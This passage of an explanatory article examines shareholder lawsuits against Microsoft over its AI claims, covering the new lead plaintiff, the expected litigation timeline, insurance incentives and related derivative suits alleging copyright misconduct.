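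The Tempus case shows how much the 1995 law demands. The lead investor gave up after deciding it had too little information to meet the law's standard, even though a short seller, who profits when a share price falls, had published a critical report on the company. In New Jersey, the judge found that the investor had not adequately alleged a false statement, scienter or a loss caused by deception, according to Mealey's *Judge* (2026).

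Apple's case involves more concrete promises than Microsoft's. The company previewed two major Siri improvements in June 2024 and promoted them when it launched the iPhone 16, but was still working on them in February 2026, according to MacRumors' *Apple Asks Judge to Toss Fraud Claims Over Siri AI, Epic Compliance* (2026). Apple's investors can point to features that didn't arrive, while Microsoft's have to argue about the quality and popularity of a product customers could already buy. But Apple may get more help from the protection for forecasts, because its promises were partly about the future.

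The Oracle case is more relevant to the dispute over spending. The D&O Diary compared it with the Microsoft suit because both focus on a steep rise in capital spending on AI. It warned that investors could bring many more such cases if companies turn out to have built too much.

The ZoomInfo decision came from the same federal district as the Microsoft case. Investors said the company had signed up customers without properly checking whether they could pay. Judge Tiffany Cartwright allowed most of their claims to go ahead, according to A&O Shearman's *Western District of Washington Declines to Dismiss Putative Class Action*. The decision shows that investors in this district can meet the 1995 law's requirements.

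Courts dismiss roughly half of all federal securities class actions. Most of the others settle, and very few reach trial. A Law360 (2025) analysis of nine rulings on motions to dismiss AI cases filed between January 2023 and June 2025 found that those cases were no more likely than average to survive. The sample is small, but it gives no reason to think that mentioning AI makes a case easier to win.

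### The new lead plaintiff

The Michigan fund that first sued Microsoft no longer leads the case. On 8 September 2026, the court appointed the National Pension Service, which manages South Korea's national pension fund, as lead plaintiff, according to Labaton Keller Sucharow's *In re Microsoft Corporation Securities Litigation* (2026). The court also made Labaton lead counsel in place of Robbins Geller, which had represented the Michigan fund.

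The change does not mean the court found fault with the first suit. Under the 1995 law, other investors had 60 days after the public notice of the case to ask to lead it. They filed their requests on 11 August, according to Kessler Topaz Meltzer & Check, another law firm that represents shareholders. The court generally prefers the investor with the largest financial stake. Congress wanted large institutions to supervise these cases, because lawyers had often run them on behalf of people who owned only a few shares.

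The Michigan fund can still share in any settlement as a member of the class. But the National Pension Service now makes the main decisions, including whether to settle. It also leads the investors suing Apple over Siri, according to MacRumors.

The next major document should be a new complaint from the National Pension Service. The pension service could drop weak allegations, such as the one about Microsoft's AI model, or add former employees as witnesses. It could also address facts that the first complaint left out, including Nadella's trading plan and Hood's October warning. Labaton posted the appointment order on its case page on 8 September but did not post a new complaint. The page's summary of the case kept the original class period and the main allegations about Copilot, spending and Azure.

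Microsoft would then normally file its motion to dismiss. Investors first sued Apple over Siri in June 2025, and Apple filed its motion eight months later, on 25 February 2026. The two sides had finished their written arguments by August, according to Kessler Topaz Meltzer & Check. At the same pace, Microsoft would file in February 2027, and both sides would finish their written arguments that summer. The GitLab case took 16 months from the first complaint to the final judgment.

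If the judge dismisses the complaint, the investors will probably get a chance to correct it. If any part survives, they can then request emails, usage reports and customer surveys. They would also need the judge's permission to represent everyone who bought shares during the class period.

Insurance gives both sides a reason to settle after that point. According to the American Bar Association article, policies for directors and officers usually exclude deliberate fraud, but most apply the exclusion only after a final ruling. Settling before that ruling can preserve insurance money that a fraud verdict could remove. This matters less for Microsoft than for most companies, because it could pay a large settlement itself.

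### The suits on Microsoft's behalf

Eric Anderson, a Microsoft shareholder, filed a derivative lawsuit on the company's behalf on 30 June 2026. Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy's *Shareholder Derivative Complaint* (2026) names 14 executives and directors, including the four executives the Michigan fund had sued. Anderson says the defendants harmed Microsoft by failing in their duties to it and by misleading its shareholders.

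In a derivative suit like this one, a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, and the company receives any money recovered. In the class action, investors are suing for their own losses, and Microsoft would probably pay any money they recover.

Suppose each case settled for $100 million. In the class action, Microsoft or its insurers would pay the money to people who had bought shares during the class period. In Anderson's case, the executives, the directors or their insurers would pay Microsoft. Spread across all of Microsoft's shares, that would be worth about 1.3 cents a share:

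$100 million ÷ 7.426 billion ≈ $0.013

Anderson would benefit no more per share than any other shareholder, although his lawyers could ask the court for a fee. Someone who bought shares in 2010 would get nothing from the class action and, as a part-owner of Microsoft, would bear a little of its cost, but would gain slightly from the derivative suit.

Anderson also faces an obstacle that the class action does not, because a company's board normally decides whether the company sues. A shareholder must either ask the board to act or show that asking would be pointless. Anderson argues that the directors cannot judge the matter fairly because they could be personally liable for how they supervised the OpenAI partnership and for approving misleading statements. Courts are often sceptical of this argument, since any shareholder could otherwise get around a board by suing all its members.

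Anderson's complaint covers a much longer period than the class action, starting in January 2022, and adds a claim about copyright. He says Microsoft's leaders allowed the company to train AI on books and other works without permission while telling shareholders that it followed copyright law. He cites earlier lawsuits by authors against Microsoft, including one over its alleged use of nearly 200,000 pirated books. In June 2026, a group of nearly 400 newspaper publishers also sued Microsoft.

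These allegations come from other cases and do not prove that Microsoft broke the law. If it did, it might have to pay damages to authors and publishers, and Anderson could argue that its leaders should repay some of that money. This part of his case could survive even if the court found that Microsoft had described Copilot honestly.

The rest of Anderson's case overlaps heavily with the class action, repeating the fund's allegations about Copilot's faults and Microsoft's low-ranking AI model. Microsoft would be denying in one case that its executives misled investors while Anderson tried to prove in the other, on Microsoft's behalf, that they had. Courts often pause derivative suits because of this conflict until they know whether the class action will survive.

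Another shareholder sued in federal court in Washington State on 10 August. The suit accuses Microsoft's leaders of promoting its AI products and its partnership with OpenAI while the company violated copyright law and fell behind other developers, according to Law360's *Microsoft Heads Accused Of Lying To Investors On AI Strategy*. Law360 calls it a "stock-drop suit", which usually means investors are seeking money for their own losses. But the allegations closely resemble Anderson's, so it could be another derivative suit.

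If the August suit does seek damages for investors, the copyright claim will have a timing problem. Authors had been suing Microsoft since 2023, so the market already knew about the accusations. The shareholder would need to show that Microsoft hid something more, and that the share price fell when it came out.

Apple's leaders face a similar case. A shareholder accuses them of knowingly using copyrighted material to develop Apple's AI, according to Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*.
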